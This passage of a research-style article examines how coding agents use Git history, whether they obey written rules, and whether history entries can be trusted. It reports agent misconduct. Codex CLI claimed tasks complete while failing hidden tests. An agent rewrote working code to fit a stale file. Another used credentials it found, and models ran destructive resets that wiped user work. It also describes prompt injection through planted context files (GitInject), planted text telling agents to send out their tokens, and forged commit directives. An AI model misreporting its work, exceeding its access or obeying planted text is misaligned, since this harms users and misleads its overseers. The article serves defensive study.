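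With the history, Nemotron opened the commit that bisect had identified, saw the deleted code and put it back. In another attempt it again suspected `rstrip()`, but it checked an earlier version of the file and found that the call predated the fault, so it left the call alone and restored the line breaks. All three attempts with history fixed all eight tests, and none of the three without it did. The diff was enough here because the repair only required restoring deleted code.

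The second case depended on the commit message. An agent working on pydantic-xml, a library that reads XML files, had added a call to `consume()`. The call marks a piece of the file as processed, so that the library doesn't later report it as unexpected. It also empties that piece, and the agent had placed it before the code that reads the contents. In one attempt without history, Qwen3-Coder-Next removed the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others.

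In an attempt with history, the same model read in the commit message that the library should stop treating processed pieces as unhandled. It kept the call but moved it after the code that reads the contents, and every test passed. The agent had learned from the message which behavior to preserve. An agent replacing Mara's fixed delay with a proper wait could use her message in the same way.

The third reading, of the same deletion in poethepoet, went wrong. The model that split the patch had written a message calling the line breaks "redundant" and claiming that "callers already handle line breaks." Qwen3-Coder-Next found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, which was the right repair, but each time it returned to the message and suggested that the tests might be wrong instead. It reached its 80-step limit without choosing between the two or changing anything. In its second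 attempt it raised similar doubts, but it restored the code, ran the tests and fixed everything.

Tom's commit message, "Remove unneeded sleep in finish_upload", also gives a confident but mistaken reason for a deletion. An agent that read only that commit might well believe it. The poethepoet agent had eight failing tests as evidence against the message it read. An agent checking history before an edit usually has no such evidence, unless a later revert contradicts the message or the agent tests the claim itself.

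A model wrote RucTangle's messages afterwards, from the patch and the project's code. They can summarize what a change seems to do, but unlike messages in a real log, they can't contain something that only the original developer knew, such as the speed of the slowest disk in use. The experiment could therefore understate the value of a good human message.

### Past fixes as leads

Agents can also use an old fix to find places where the same fault remains. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described an example in February 2026, when the company released Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model to look for security flaws in the latest versions of open-source projects, and gave it ordinary analysis tools without special instructions on how to use them.

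One project was GhostScript, which processes PostScript and PDF files. Claude first tried fuzzing, which feeds a program many random inputs to see what crashes it, and then read through the code. Neither approach found anything significant. Claude then searched the Git history and soon found a commit that had fixed a security problem. After working out what the commit had changed, it looked for other calls to the same function and found one without the fix. It confirmed the flaw by building a file that crashed GhostScript.

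Mara's commit could serve the same purpose. It records that `close()` returns before the data is on disk, so an agent could look for other functions that use a file immediately after closing it. The photo service's backups might have the same fault, and nothing in `uploads.py` would show that.

The GhostScript case is a single success, and there was no comparison run in which the agent couldn't read the commit history. Carlini and colleagues had validated more than 500 serious flaws by then, but they don't say how many came from reading old commits. Attackers can also use the method, because they can read a public project's fixes as easily as its maintainers can.

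### From repair to prevention

None of these studies measures how often history stops an agent from removing code that a program needs. Lin and colleagues tested how well agents organize commits, but they do not establish whether a better history helps the next agent. The closest evidence is CommitLore's own test, described earlier, but its agents saw records written for the purpose rather than an ordinary log.

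Reading history could help more with prevention than with repair. In both experiments that compared several models, the ones that did best without history gained least from it, which suggests that history might add little for the strongest current models. But a strong model can do without history in a repair task because the code and the failing test contain most of what it needs. No model could infer a clause in a customer's contract from the code, so when code was written for a reason like that, a strong model may need the history as much as a weak one does.

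It could also be smaller, because an agent planning an ordinary edit has no failing test to guide its search.

An experiment on prevention should avoid the problems in the repair studies. Agents would change working code that has hidden tests for behavior explained only in the history. One group would get no history, a second the real history, and a third an equally long extract from an unrelated part of the project. The third group would show how much of any gain comes from varying the prompt alone. Every group should get the same number of attempts, and the score should count new breakage as well as mistakes avoided.

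### What the reading costs

In the experiment by Kondo and colleagues described earlier, Claude Code's searches cost an average of $0.166 and took an average of 50 seconds. Checking a planned edit may cost less, since one `git log -L` command often covers the affected lines, but it may cost more if the agent also reads linked bug reports.

Adding an extract to the prompt is cheaper still. Shi and colleagues found that successful repairs with a single extract generally cost no more than those without history. There were two exceptions, the simplest Java bugs and the long lists of function names. Trying the three extracts in turn until a patch passed the tests cost more, as the averages per bug show:

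| Bugs | Diff only | Up to three extracts in turn | Ratio | Extra bugs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 854 Java | $0.034 | $0.067 | 2.0 | 139 |
| 501 Python | $0.086 | $0.118 | 1.4 | 89 |

This works out to about 20 cents per additional bug solved. That is a good price, but a team might get much the same result by running the agent again without history.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, memory raised the average cost of a task from $0.58 to $0.68 when the agent succeeded both with and without it. When the agent failed both ways, the cost rose from $0.59 to $0.87, so fruitless searches were among the most expensive. The search tools took only 0.22 seconds per task, and the model's own processing took almost all the rest of the time. The file summaries added a setup cost of about $46 per project, at $0.23 each.

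At Kondo and colleagues' averages, an agent that repeats the search before every edit would spend $3.32 and almost 17 minutes searching history in a session with twenty edits. It can avoid much of this by searching once for each function it plans to change.

### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an edit would break something that the history explains, *r* the chance that the check then prevents the failure, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. Let *c* be the price of the search, *f* the chance of a false alarm and *F* the cost of dealing with one. A check pays for itself on average when

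*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *f* × *F*

Suppose the check prevents half of such failures and each failure costs $500. These two inputs are illustrative, but the search price of $0.166 is measured. Without false alarms, the check pays for itself if *p* is above 0.166 / 250, or about 1 in 1,500. If 2% of checks also raise a false alarm that costs $20 of someone's time, the expected cost per check rises to $0.566 and *p* must be above about 1 in 440.

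False alarms therefore cost more than twice as much as the search in this example. Making searches cheaper would help less than making them more accurate. The result also depends heavily on the other inputs:

| Illustrative assumptions, with a $0.166 search | *p* must be above about |
|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5, *L* = $500, no false alarms | 1 in 1,500 |
| The same, with 2% false alarms at $20 | 1 in 440 |
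| The same, with 5% false alarms at $20 | 1 in 210 |
| 2% false alarms, but the check prevents only one failure in ten | 1 in 90 |
| 2% false alarms, *r* = 0.5, but a failure costs only $50 | 1 in 44 |
| 2% false alarms, *r* = 0.5, and a failure costs $5,000 | 1 in 4,400 |

Nobody has measured *p*, but the quality of a project's records limits it. Suppose one edit in a hundred would break something that exists for a hidden reason. In the sample by Sun and colleagues, 10 of 63 commit messages gave the reason for the change. If a project's history recorded the same share of hidden reasons, *p* would be about 1 in 630. The check would then be worthwhile if it raised no false alarms, but not if 2% of checks raised one.

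If agents can also read bug reports and reviews, the share rises to 34 of 63 and *p* to about 1 in 185. Each check would then save an average of $1.35 and cost $0.57, leaving $0.78 to pay for the extra reading. A project whose commits link to good bug reports should therefore probably let agents open them.

By the same arithmetic, checking can save money for some edits and not others. If *p* is 1 in 630 overall, and deletions are a tenth of all edits but half of the harmful ones, then *p* is about 1 in 126 for deletions, well above the threshold of 1 in 440. For all other edits it is about 1 in 1,100, well below the threshold. In this example, a rule requiring checks only for deletions would save money, but extending it to every edit would lose money overall.

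The formula leaves out the possibility that reading history makes an agent's other changes worse, as it seemed to for five of the six models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Even one extra $500 failure per thousand edits would add 50 cents to the cost of each check, nearly as much as the search and the false alarms combined. A team that tries out a history check should count the tests its agents newly break as well as the old mistakes they avoid.

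## Whether agents obey prohibitions they can read

Mara's directive prohibits removing or shortening the delay unless `finish_upload` waits for the flush thread in another way. An agent with access to the repository could still delete the delay. It might never search the log and so miss the directive. It might misread the directive, perhaps deciding that a retry counts as another way of waiting. Or it might understand the directive and delete the delay anyway because the user asked for faster tests. A better search tool would help only in the first case and clearer wording only in the second, so the project needs a test or an approval rule to guard against an agent that knowingly breaks the directive.

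Nobody seems to have measured these steps for rules in commit history. Researchers have tested agents on rules in context files, contributor guidelines and prompts.

### Finding the rule

Harnesses usually load context files such as AGENTS.md automatically, but agents have to look for most other rules, as they do for commit messages. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) draws on 455 rules about AI-generated contributions from 102 open-source communities, some of which ban such contributions outright. Agents read a rule file other than AGENTS.md on their own initiative in only 3.5% of its runs.

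Agents often don't read a project's rules even when told where to find them. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, October 2026) presents SWE-CC, a benchmark in which agents must fix 500 bugs in 12 Python projects and package each fix as a pull request. The prompt included the web address of the project's contributor documentation and an instruction to consult it before starting. Across four models and two harnesses, agents tried to fetch the documentation in 28.9% of runs and obtained some of its text in 12.6%. More than half of the attempts failed, sometimes because the harness cut off the output. With the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.6 Luna obtained text in 43.2% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 0.6%.

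In a second set of runs, Dang and colleagues put the rules in a local file and told agents to read it. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs. Git history is also local, so an agent told to run a specific command would probably find Mara's directive more often than 12.6% of the time. The command would have to show the directive, though, and a plain `git log --oneline` would leave it out.

### Understanding the rule

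Dhuri gave four agents the same 278-word rules file. It required any handler that can be retried to check a key supplied by the caller, so that repeating a request has no further effect. It also told agents to implement exactly what each task asked and to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. One of the agents, Codex CLI, began demanding the key on routes whose tasks hadn't mentioned one, which lowered its pass rate on the hidden tests from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests.

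The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Dhuri, who wrote the hidden tests, concedes that the file's text can support Codex CLI's reading, so the rule's poor wording partly explains Codex CLI's result. Maintainers who write directives will make the same kind of mistake and may not notice if they test the wording on only one agent.

An agent also has to work out whether a rule still applies. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents an outdated AGENTS.md that conflicted with the project's code. Claude Code's choices matched the code only 7.5% of the time, and Codex CLI's 0.8%. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the rates of matching the code to 94.4%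 and 88.3%, and the rewriting stopped.

A directive in an old commit message can also become outdated, as Mara's would if the storage library were replaced. But telling agents always to trust the code would be risky, because Mara's message was still right during the six days in September 2024 when the code wrongly omitted the delay. It would be better to tell agents to check whether the reason in the message still holds.

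### Following the rule

To measure whether agents follow guidelines, Dang and colleagues first turned the guidelines into programs that check compliance. Claude Opus 5 split the 12 projects' documentation into 1,759 rules and kept the 823 that were mandatory, applied to contributors and left evidence that a program could inspect. It then wrote a checker for each, with one part to test whether the rule applies and another to test whether the agent obeyed it. SymPy, for example, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, so the checker finds each commit the agent made and measures that line.

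Each checker had to pass small test cases, normally one that obeys the rule, one that breaks it and one where it doesn't apply. Two reviewers then examined 150 checkers, and their estimated acceptance rate was 87.2% after weighting for project size. Most of the faults the reviewers disagreed about involved checkers that applied a rule too widely.

When agents had only the web address, they violated 43.1% of the applicable rules on which a checker could reach a verdict. When they had the rules in a local file, they still violated about 34%. Having the text therefore cut the violation rate by only about a fifth. The effect depended heavily on the kind of rule, as these results for the OpenHands harness show:

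| Kind of rule | Obeyed with a web address | Obeyed with a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Git and commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull request and release details | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |

Agents mostly write in a project's usual style whether or not they have read its style guide, so the guide adds little. Commit conventions, however, are arbitrary and differ between projects. Django, for instance, requires an issue number in the message, while Flask forbids one. An agent has to read such a rule to know it, but can then follow it easily. Mara's directive is also impossible to guess, so there is reason to expect that reading it would change what agents do, but it is harder to follow than a message format because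 it gets in the way of the task.

The 43.1% figure overstates how often agents ignore ordinary engineering rules. The published counts imply that rules on AI-assisted contributions account for about 39% of the violations, and that agents broke about a third of the other applicable rules. Some of the rules on AI-assisted contributions require a person to certify that they have read and understood the change, which an agent working alone can't honestly do.

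In the runs that fixed the bug, 50.3% of violations concerned how the agent worked, such as committing without running the tests first, rather than the final code or commit message. Someone who inspected only the patch would miss them. The benchmark also puts rules about disclosing how the work was produced in this group, so missing AI disclosures probably make up a good part of it. Skipping a required history check would also belong in this group, because a patch looks the same whether or not the agent ran `git log`.

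### Rules that agents always or never follow

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measured obedience in real projects. It linked 621 versions of context files to 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 repositories while those versions were in force. One model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, and another wrote scripts to check whether they were followed. Only 2,053 instructions had both a usable script and a relevant commit. Many were excluded because following them leaves no trace in the files, as with "run the linter".

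On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. This split is partly due to small samples, since half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer. But among instructions with at least five, agents still followed 86.2% either every time or never.

A faulty script would produce the same pattern. Voria and colleagues checked 94 scripts by hand and found only 67 correct. The most common error was to treat an example in the instruction as a literal requirement, such as demanding one specific filename. A script like that can fail every commit even when the agent follows the instruction, so the share of instructions that agents never follow may be well below 37.3%. The results can also overstate how much instructions influence agents, because many scripts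 report compliance when they find nothing to check, and an agent may do what an instruction says for other reasons.

| Category | Instructions checked | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

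Of these differences, only the one between implementation details and testing held up when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. Mean compliance was 66.0% for GitHub Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held up under the same exclusion, but its lead over Codex did not. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences in the instructions each agent was given, so Copilot may have had easier ones.

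If agents really do either always or never obey a given prohibition, a maintainer should test each important one separately, because an agent's obeying five rules in AGENTS.md is weak evidence that it will obey the sixth.

### Many rules at once

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) put the rules directly in the prompt, so the agents didn't have to find them. Its benchmark has 358 programming tasks with 2,836 constraints, such as editing only certain folders or reproducing a bug before fixing it. The best of the 19 pairings of model and harness tested, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints.

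The same configuration met every requirement in only 19.0% of tasks. This measure also includes 600 items about how constraints fit together, such as whether the agent did things in the right order, which brings the average to 9.6 items per task. It is slightly harsh, because when the prompt ranked two conflicting constraints, an agent that rightly sacrificed the less important one still failed the task. If an agent had an independent 69% chance of meeting each item, which was Opus 4.8's rate over all items, it would pass only about 3% of tasks of average length. The actual figure is much higher, which suggests that failures cluster in some tasks.

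Agents were better at staying within limits than at following procedures. Averaged over 14 of the configurations, they met 66.6% of the constraints on what they could modify, 50.1% of those on workflow and 41.0% of those on reporting. They followed requirements to do one thing before another 46.7% of the time. Zhu and colleagues point out that a cautious agent can often satisfy a prohibition without doing anything. By this measure, "do not remove the delay" should be easier to obey than "run `git log` before you edit". A project that relies on agents running `git log` to find the prohibition therefore depends on the kind of rule they break more often.

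Zhu and colleagues also had a model label 20,726 failures by apparent cause. It attributed 38.2% to the agent not noticing the constraint, 21.9% to the agent noticing it but ranking it below something else, and about 13% to misunderstandings. The model guessed these causes afterwards from the text of each constraint and the judge's reasoning. If the guesses are roughly right, agents often overlook rules in their own prompt, and a directive in the middle of a long log would be easier to miss.

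Compliance also depends on the harness. GPT-5.4-Mini satisfied 58.5% of all items in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, so a team that switches harnesses can't assume the same model will comply as often.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that better prompts can't fix such failures, because agents misuse their tools even when they have the knowledge they need. In tests of mostly 2025 models, agents altered text they had been given and made unnecessary changes to their working environment. A set of guidelines and purpose-built tools cut the average rate of misbehavior by 52% in one harness and 32% in another. This supports changing what agents can do, which ContextCov's checks also try to do. But many of the boundaries, such as not creating unrequested files, were unstated, so the benchmark tests restraint more than obedience to written rules.

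### When agents rarely try to cross the line

Dhuri's study comes closest to testing prohibitions that matter for security. Three of the four agents met four boundaries in small invented projects, with their permission prompts switched off:

- A service refused a request, and the documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use".
- The agent's access had expired, and a more powerful access token and a destructive administrator command were within reach.
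- Text in the project told the agent to send its access token to another address.
- A file recommended installing an invented package that the task didn't need.

Each agent worked on five projects per boundary under three conditions: with no rules file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of similar length. For the first three boundaries, which involved network requests, Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without a gate that blocked forbidden requests. Because of an error in the launch script, those conditions ran only with the gate. Dhuri discovered the error 18 days after the runs ended and reported it. Without the ungated runs, the study can show how often agents tried to make forbidden requests, but not how often they would have succeeded.

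The agents tried this in five of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode with a DeepSeek model made all five attempts. With so few attempts, the study could hardly have detected an effect of the file. Even if the file had prevented every attempt, the difference between three and zero in 45 runs each could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Dhuri would have needed roughly 670 runs in each condition to have a good chance of detecting that the file halved the rate. The result is compatible with the file being useless or very effective, and Dhuri gives no verdict on any of the four boundaries.

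In one secondary result, the rules file may have changed an agent's behavior. Without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs. With the file, which said never to use a credential it had not been given for the task, it tried once in five runs and the gate blocked it. The change is large, but it comes from one agent on five small projects and was one of many outcomes Dhuri measured.

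### What carries over to commit history

The evidence on context files mostly concerns understanding and following, because the harness does the finding. For a rule in the log, all three steps have to succeed. Let *b* be the share of runs in which an agent would do the forbidden thing if nobody had forbidden it. Let *f* be the chance that it finds the rule, *u* the chance that it then understands the rule, and *o* the chance that it then obeys. The share of runs that break the rule is

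*V* = *b* × (1 − *f* × *u* × *o*)

Suppose that *b*, the violation rate when agents don't find the rule, is 50%, and that agents understand and obey 80% of the rules they find. Dang and colleagues observed that agents found the rule in 12.6% of runs when they had only a web address, which would reduce violations only to 45%. With a local file, agents found it in 91.6% of runs, which would reduce violations to about 13%. The 50% and 80% are invented, and agents may find directives in a log more or less often than in either case. But the calculation suggests that a project with good directives would gain most from having the harness deliver them before an edit.

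Agents could also be more likely to notice a rule if it appears by itself when it applies. A context file may contain dozens of instructions, most of them irrelevant to the current edit, whereas the harness could show only Mara's directive, just before the agent changes the line it protects. None of these studies tested this approach.

An agent may be less likely to obey a prohibition in a commit message than one in a context file. The harness presents AGENTS.md as instructions, but the output of `git log` looks like any other data the agent reads, and a cautious agent has reason not to follow instructions it finds in data. A revert is weaker still, because the agent would have to infer the prohibition from the fact that somebody undid a change.

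### An experiment with directives and reverts

No published study seems to have tested whether agents obey a directive they find in a commit message, or whether they treat a revert as a prohibition. Lin and colleagues name three recent projects that read commit history (Code Researcher, HAFixAgent and Stetsenko's Lore), but none tested either question. CommitLore's test comes closer, but the tool delivered its records to the agents instead of leaving the agents to find them.

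A direct test would use working projects in which the easiest way to do the task breaks a prohibition, as with the request to speed up the upload tests. The visible tests should pass either way, so that only the prohibition stands in the agent's way. Researchers would assign runs at random to these groups:

| Group | What the agent can read | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | A neutral commit message of the same length | How often agents break the rule by default |
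| Directive in the log | The directive, if the agent searches for it | Finding, understanding and following together |
| Revert in the log | A removal and its revert, with no reason given | Whether agents infer a prohibition |
| Delivered directive | The same directive, which the harness shows before the edit | Understanding and following |
| Context file | The same words in AGENTS.md | Whether agents give a context file more authority |

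The harness's record would show whether the agent found the directive, that is, whether the directive reached the model before the edit. To test whether the agent understood it, researchers could copy the session after it ends and ask the copy which of several edits the directive allows, such as cutting the delay to 160 milliseconds or waiting for the flush thread. Using a copy keeps the question from influencing the run. A hidden test on a slow disk would show whether the agent preserved the behavior. Researchers should also check the record of the work for forbidden steps that the agent later undid.

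Some tasks should meet the directive's exception, making it correct to delete the delay, for example because `close()` now waits for the disk. Otherwise an agent that never deletes anything would get a perfect score.

If agents rarely break a prohibition, its effect is hard to measure, so the researchers should first run the tasks without it and keep those in which agents take the forbidden action about half the time. About 170 runs per group would then usually be enough to detect a drop from 50% to 35%, though they would need more if many runs shared the same few tasks.

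## Whether a history record can be trusted as authentic

If model developers trained agents to obey every directive in the log, Mara's delay would be safe from careless agents. But an attacker who could get a directive into the log could protect a flaw in the same way. A false `Supersedes` line could also release an agent from Mara's rule. The more firmly an agent obeys the history, the more harm a false entry can do. An agent that ignores all directives avoids that harm but loses the benefit of the true ones.

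The solution is to check who is responsible for an entry before deciding how much to trust it. Git provides some of what this check requires.

### What a commit identifier proves

Git stores the commit in which Mara explained the delay as a short piece of text:

```
$ git cat-file -p c7719ae
tree 9d41e07
parent 71aa0de
author Mara Lind <mara@photos.example> 1772011380 +0100
committer Mara Lind <mara@photos.example> 1772011380 +0100

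Explain the delay in finish_upload
...
```

The commit's identifier is a hash of this text, a fixed-length string that would be completely different if a single character changed. The `tree` line is a hash that covers every file in that version, and the `parent` line covers the history before it. If somebody changed "Do not remove" to "Remove" in the old message, the commit would get a new identifier, and so would every commit after it. Anyone who kept an old identifier or an old clone could detect the change.

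An agent in a fresh clone has no earlier record of the history to compare it with. It can use the commit hashes to check that the history is internally consistent, but a history that somebody rewrote yesterday would also pass that check.

The author's name and the date in a commit are free text. gittuf, a security layer for Git repositories, doesn't use them to identify anyone because, according to its design document, they "may be trivially spoofed". Beside the delay, `git blame` prints whatever name the person or program making the commit entered. A commit that somebody else made in Mara's name would still have a valid identifier.

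### What signatures and branch records add

A developer can sign a commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed that exact commit. But OpenSSF (2024), an open-source security foundation, points out that Git doesn't specify which developers' keys to trust for a given repository. The project has to keep its own list of trusted keys, in a place where neither the agent nor an outside contributor can edit it.

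A signature shows whose key signed a commit, but not whether the commit message is true. If Roeckx had signed the Debian patch, its description would still have been wrong. A valid signature from Mara's key also doesn't prove that she read the message, because an agent with access to the key can sign as her. Squashing and rebasing discard the original signatures, since both create new commits.

Git can sign commits, but it doesn't sign branches, which are movable pointers to commits. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) describes how a hostile server can move a branch back to an earlier commit that is genuine and properly signed. If the photo service's server moved the main branch back to `b27e650`, an agent would receive only genuine commits, but Mara's revert would be missing, so Tom's removal of the delay would appear to be the latest change to it.

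gittuf addresses this with a signed log of branch movements, which it stores in the repository. Each entry names a branch, the commit it now points to and the hash of the previous entry, and whoever moved the branch signs it. A separate policy states whose keys count. In the design document's notation, the photo service's policy could include these rules:

```
protect-main:    {git:refs/heads/main} -> (2, {Mara, Tom, Ines})
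protect-uploads: {file:uploads.py}     -> (1, {Mara})
```

One gittuf rule requires two of three people to authorize a change to the main branch, and another requires Mara's authorization for a change to `uploads.py`. Anyone who can clone the repository can check that people followed these rules without relying on the server, which ordinary branch protection doesn't allow. In a New Jersey Institute of Technology article, a gittuf researcher explains that an attacker with enough privileges could loosen a policy, exploit the change and then restore the original policy, which is hard to trace afterwards. gittuf also signs and logs changes to the policy itself.

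It has two limits that matter for agents. First, a change to a branch or file that no rule covers passes automatically, so a successful check means little in a repository with few rules. Second, the design has no defense against a server that sends an old copy of everything, including the log, because developers talk to one another and would notice. An agent in a new container has nobody to talk to, but the harness could record the number of the last log entry it saw and reject any copy that ends earlier.

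SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for software supply-chain security, defines four levels of assurance for a project's history. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 requires the hosting service to preserve the history, which in Git means prohibiting force-pushes, and to issue a record of how each new version was created. Level 3 requires continuous enforcement of the organization's own rules, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

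A SLSA level applies only from the day a project adopts it. If the photo service reached level 4 this year, the standard would not cover Mara's 2023 commit, though it would cover a new commit that repeated her reasons. SLSA also lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot" from review if nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or code. A coding agent could formally meet that condition even though a stranger can influence its actions through the text it reads.

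| Mechanism | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commit identifier | The commit and its ancestors match what somebody saw earlier | Who made the commit |
| Signature | The holder of a key vouched for the commit | Whether the message is true, and whether the project accepted it |
| Protected branch | The server accepted the change under its current rules | Whether somebody briefly changed the rules |
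| gittuf | Authorized people moved the branch | Whether the whole copy is out of date |
| SLSA level 4 | Two trusted people agreed to the change | Everything before the project adopted the level |

### Work that never reaches the record

These protections apply only to committed changes. GitHub's *How to undo (almost) anything with Git* (2015) warns that Git can't recover changes that nobody committed. Agents sometimes destroy such changes by accident.

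*IA borra código al deshacer commit* (Blanco, 2026) reports on Destructive Reach, a benchmark that the developer devdoc83 published on Kaggle. A model receives an ordinary request along with the repository's status, log and file list, and replies with one command. Of the 36 models that answered all ten scored requests, 19 responded to "Undo my last commit, I don't want it" with `git reset --hard HEAD~1`. That command undid the commit but also discarded uncommitted changes to a notes file the user hadn't mentioned.

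The models averaged 9.4 out of 10 when nothing blocked their commands, so this one request must account for most of their failures. The test is somewhat artificial, because a real agent can ask a question or make a backup first. devdoc83 also makes Termaxa, a gate meant to block dangerous commands, but it performed poorly in the benchmark. It denied 117 commands, of which 116 were correct and harmless, and did not deny any of the 19 resets.

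*A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes a similar loss in September. One agent added 25 draft posts to a file, and the supervising agent erased them all with `git rebase --skip`.

Such an accident can also leave a gap in the history that a later agent can't detect. If Mara had written her comment about the flush thread but not committed it, a hard reset would have deleted it, and the next agent to read the log would have found no explanation. adamj.eu's *Git* (2024) recommends `git reset --keep`, which undoes the commit but keeps uncommitted changes, and stops if it would overwrite them. For commits that other people have, GitLab's *Revert and undo changes* advises a revert instead. A harness could block `--hard` whenever `git status` lists uncommitted work.

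### Text that outsiders plant

Agents also read text from people who want to mislead them. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that automatically review pull requests from strangers, using real workflows in temporary repositories. Harnesses loaded context files from the pull request under review, so the model received unmerged text as guidance from the project's operator. In one scenario, a planted file narrowed the scope of the review, and Claude did not report a security flaw that it had reported when the file was absent.

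Seven of the nine models followed the planted files in both of the attacks that applied to them, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. The same text was much less effective in a pull request's description. In ten of 14 paired comparisons among the seven susceptible models, the attack succeeded through the context file but not through the description. Each result rests on five runs, so even a model that resisted all five might still follow the text fairly often. But the pattern suggests that a model's resistance depends heavily on whether the harness presents text as an instruction or as data.

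Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defenses against nine attacks and checked how many of five harmless review tasks still worked:

| Defense | Attacks that still succeeded | Harmless tasks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Not storing the workflow's access token in the checkout | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Removing Markdown files from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
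| All three of these | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Reviewing only listed authors' work | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Restricting tools prevented the credential thefts that relied on shell commands. It didn't prevent an attack that ran up the project's bill or the four attacks on the agent's judgment, which needed no tools because the agent only had to leave something out of its review. The author filter stopped all nine attacks, but they all came from people outside the list, so that result was almost guaranteed. The filter also denies automated review to every new contributor and doesn't protect against a misleading file that somebody has already merged.

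The same limits would apply to a history check. An agent with read-only access to the log can't leak much, but a false message in the log could still change the agent's decision.

Running old code is riskier than reading it. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted harmful code in 20 real projects and gave Codex, with GPT-5.4, ordinary tasks in 1,920 runs. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% when it was to set up the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Security rules in the prompt made the agent warn users more often but didn't significantly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. These results are a reason to run `git bisect`, which executes old versions, only in a container without credentials or network access.

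Neither study planted false commit messages, so their results don't show how often a forged directive would work. But an outsider's text can easily get into the log through the description of a squashed pull request.

### Which directives bind an agent

The evidence supports having an agent treat everything in the history as evidence about the code, but treat a directive as binding only if somebody entitled to set that rule merged it. If a directive is binding, the agent doesn't make the forbidden change until the directive's exception applies or somebody entitled to lift the rule agrees.

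The harness should decide which directives qualify, because a forged directive and a real one look the same to the model:

```
for each directive about the lines the agent wants to change:
    if its commit is in the history of the protected branch,
    and an owner of the file signed or approved that commit,
    and no later commit that an owner approved has cancelled it:
        show it to the agent as a rule
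    otherwise:
        show it as an unverified claim, with its source
```

An ordinary commit doesn't record who approved it, so the harness has to get that from the hosting service or from gittuf's signed approvals. The harness should take the list of owners from the protected branch, because taking it from the change under review would repeat the mistake that GitInject exposed.

Here is how the rule treats three notes with the same words, "Do not remove the delay":

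| Where the note is | Status | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A commit on the main branch, signed with Mara's key | Binding | Keep the delay, wait for the flush thread in another way, or ask Mara |
| An unsigned commit on the main branch under Mara's name, with no record that she approved it | Evidence | Check whether `close()` still returns before the flush finishes |
| A stranger's open pull request, with a valid signature | A claim without authority | Check the claim against the code on the main branch if it seems relevant |

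Most existing notes are in the second group, because few projects have signed everything from the start. An agent loses little by treating these notes as evidence if they give a reason. Mara's 2023 message names a mechanism, and the flush thread is in the code no matter who wrote the message. If GitHub's records showed that she had approved the unsigned commit, the message would belong in the first group.

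The stranger's signature proves only that the stranger wrote the note. The agent may well keep the delay in this case too, but its reason would be the flush thread it found, not the note. If Mara herself had put the note on an unmerged branch, it would still be a draft, and the agent could ask her about it.

The weak point is that someone can approve a pull request without meaning to approve every sentence in it. Mara might approve a stranger's useful bug fix without noticing a directive at the end of the description. The project could list new directives separately in the approval request, or accept them only in commits that an owner has signed.

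### When obeying a false prohibition is the costlier mistake

Because checking authority takes effort, it makes sense to demand more proof for a note that permits something than for one that prohibits it. A false permission usually does more damage. An agent that wrongly believes `close()` now waits for the disk can bring back zero-size files, while one that wrongly believes it must keep the delay only leaves uploads 200 milliseconds slower than necessary. This is another reason to require an owner's approval for `Supersedes` lines.

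This asymmetry depends on the costs. Let *q* be the chance that a prohibition is false, *W* the cost of obeying it if it is false, and *B* the cost of ignoring it if it is true. Obeying is cheaper on average when *qW* < (1 − *q*)*B*, or

*q* < *B* / (*W* + *B*)

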